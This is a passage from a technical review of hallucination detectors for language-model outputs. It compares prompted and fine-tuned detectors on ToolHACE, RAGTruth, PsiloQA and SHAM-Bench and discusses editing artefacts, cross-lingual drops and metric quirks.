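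Extracting information from documents also requires exact wording in a fixed format. In *Problem Solved?* (2025), five demonstrations lowered the average exact-match F1 of three models from 0.650 to 0.580. In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which always used three demonstrations, scores changed with the demonstrations chosen, and more complex ones weren't consistently better.

### Testing the trained model's lead

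The training and test answers in ToolHACE went through the same kinds of edits, so a trained detector could learn to recognise traces of the editing. Ivanov and colleagues found and removed two such traces. One was that 99% of the missing-tool answers in the first version ended with a question starting "Would you like". The researchers reworded these questions and added similar offers to correct answers.

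The other trace was length, because overgeneration made answers longer than usual and undergeneration made them shorter. The researchers therefore added examples that kept these answers but changed the dialogue to make them correct.

Less obvious traces may remain. The paper doesn't report a test with the tool replies deleted, like the one Chundru and Biswas ran on HaluEval without the source texts.

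The Glaive result is some evidence that the procedure for inserting errors does not leave a strong trace. After training on Glaive dialogues with errors inserted by the same procedure, Qwen scored only 55.96% at the response level on ToolHACE. But only 14% of the Glaive examples were correct answers, and the traces removed from ToolHACE may still have been present in Glaive.

The trained Qwen's response-level score fell from 95.40% on the English test to 46.55% on a Russian one, which gives more reason for doubt. The Russian result appears only in the table, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers made the test. If it has the same mix of classes as the English one, Qwen missed about two thirds of the errors. Dates and prices look much the same in Russian, yet F1 on answer mismatch fell from 92.8% to 29.5%. The detector evidently learned something that depends on English, although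 fine-tuning on English alone could have caused this without any editing traces. Nobody ran the prompted models on the Russian test, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

The span-level score fell only from 78.95% to 73.77%, because it leaves out the errors that Qwen missed. A developer who looked only at this score could think the detector worked well in Russian.

The paper also has no separate score for natural errors, so it is unclear how well the detector handles them. Ivanov and colleagues show that natural and edited-in errors fall into the four hallucinated classes in broadly similar proportions. Overgeneration, for example, makes up 30% of the natural errors and 35% of the edited-in ones. But edited-in errors could still be easier to detect than natural errors of the same type.

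### Moving a trained detector to other data

None of the detectors trained on other collections reached 48% at the span level on ToolHACE, while every prompted model scored at least 63%. At the response level, however, the Qwen trained on RAGTruth scored 72.00%, higher than any prompted model. It could often detect that an answer was wrong without marking the words labeled in ToolHACE.

Datasets differ in how much of an answer is wrong. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), 5.6% of the tokens in RAGTruth are hallucinated, compared with 53% in PsiloQA's English data. A detector trained on PsiloQA may therefore learn to flag too much text. After training on PsiloQA, ModernBERT-large flagged nearly every answer in ToolHACE and scored 4.91% at the span level, compared with 44.22% after training on RAGTruth. Yet *When Models Lie, We Learn*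 (2025), which introduced PsiloQA, found that PsiloQA transferred better than RAGTruth in its own tests, so the best training set evidently depends on where the detector will be used.

Huang and Lane (2026) make a broader comparison in *SHAM-Bench*, using 6,461 model outputs in which people had marked the errors, most of them natural. The table gives span-level F1 for GPT-5-mini, which was prompted with an instruction and allowed to reason, and for Niu and colleagues' Llama 2 13B, which was trained on RAGTruth.

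| Task | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Llama 2 13B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a source (RAGTruth) | 0.603 | 0.865 |
| Business descriptions (RAGTruth) | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| Summaries (RAGTruth and two other collections) | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Questions without a source | 0.402 | 0.367 |
| Biographies | 0.525 | 0.354 |
| Translation | 0.435 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.498 | 0.518 |

The trained model led only on the two tasks drawn entirely from RAGTruth, and much of its lead there probably comes from raising fewer false alarms. The benchmark averages the scores of individual answers, and an answer apparently gets a full score when neither the detector nor the annotators mark anything in it. About 82% of RAGTruth's answers to questions contain no hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.82 in the first row.

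GPT-5-mini also found more errors than its F1 suggests. Its spans overlapped with 75% of the human-marked spans, but the boundaries were often far off. Spans that were too long ran over by 23 words on average. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the human-marked spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of these misses to the human label. They treat this figure as approximate because no person checked GPT-5.4's judgements.

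Reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's average from 0.425 to 0.498. An automatic prompt optimiser, given only five labelled examples per task, left the average at 0.497.
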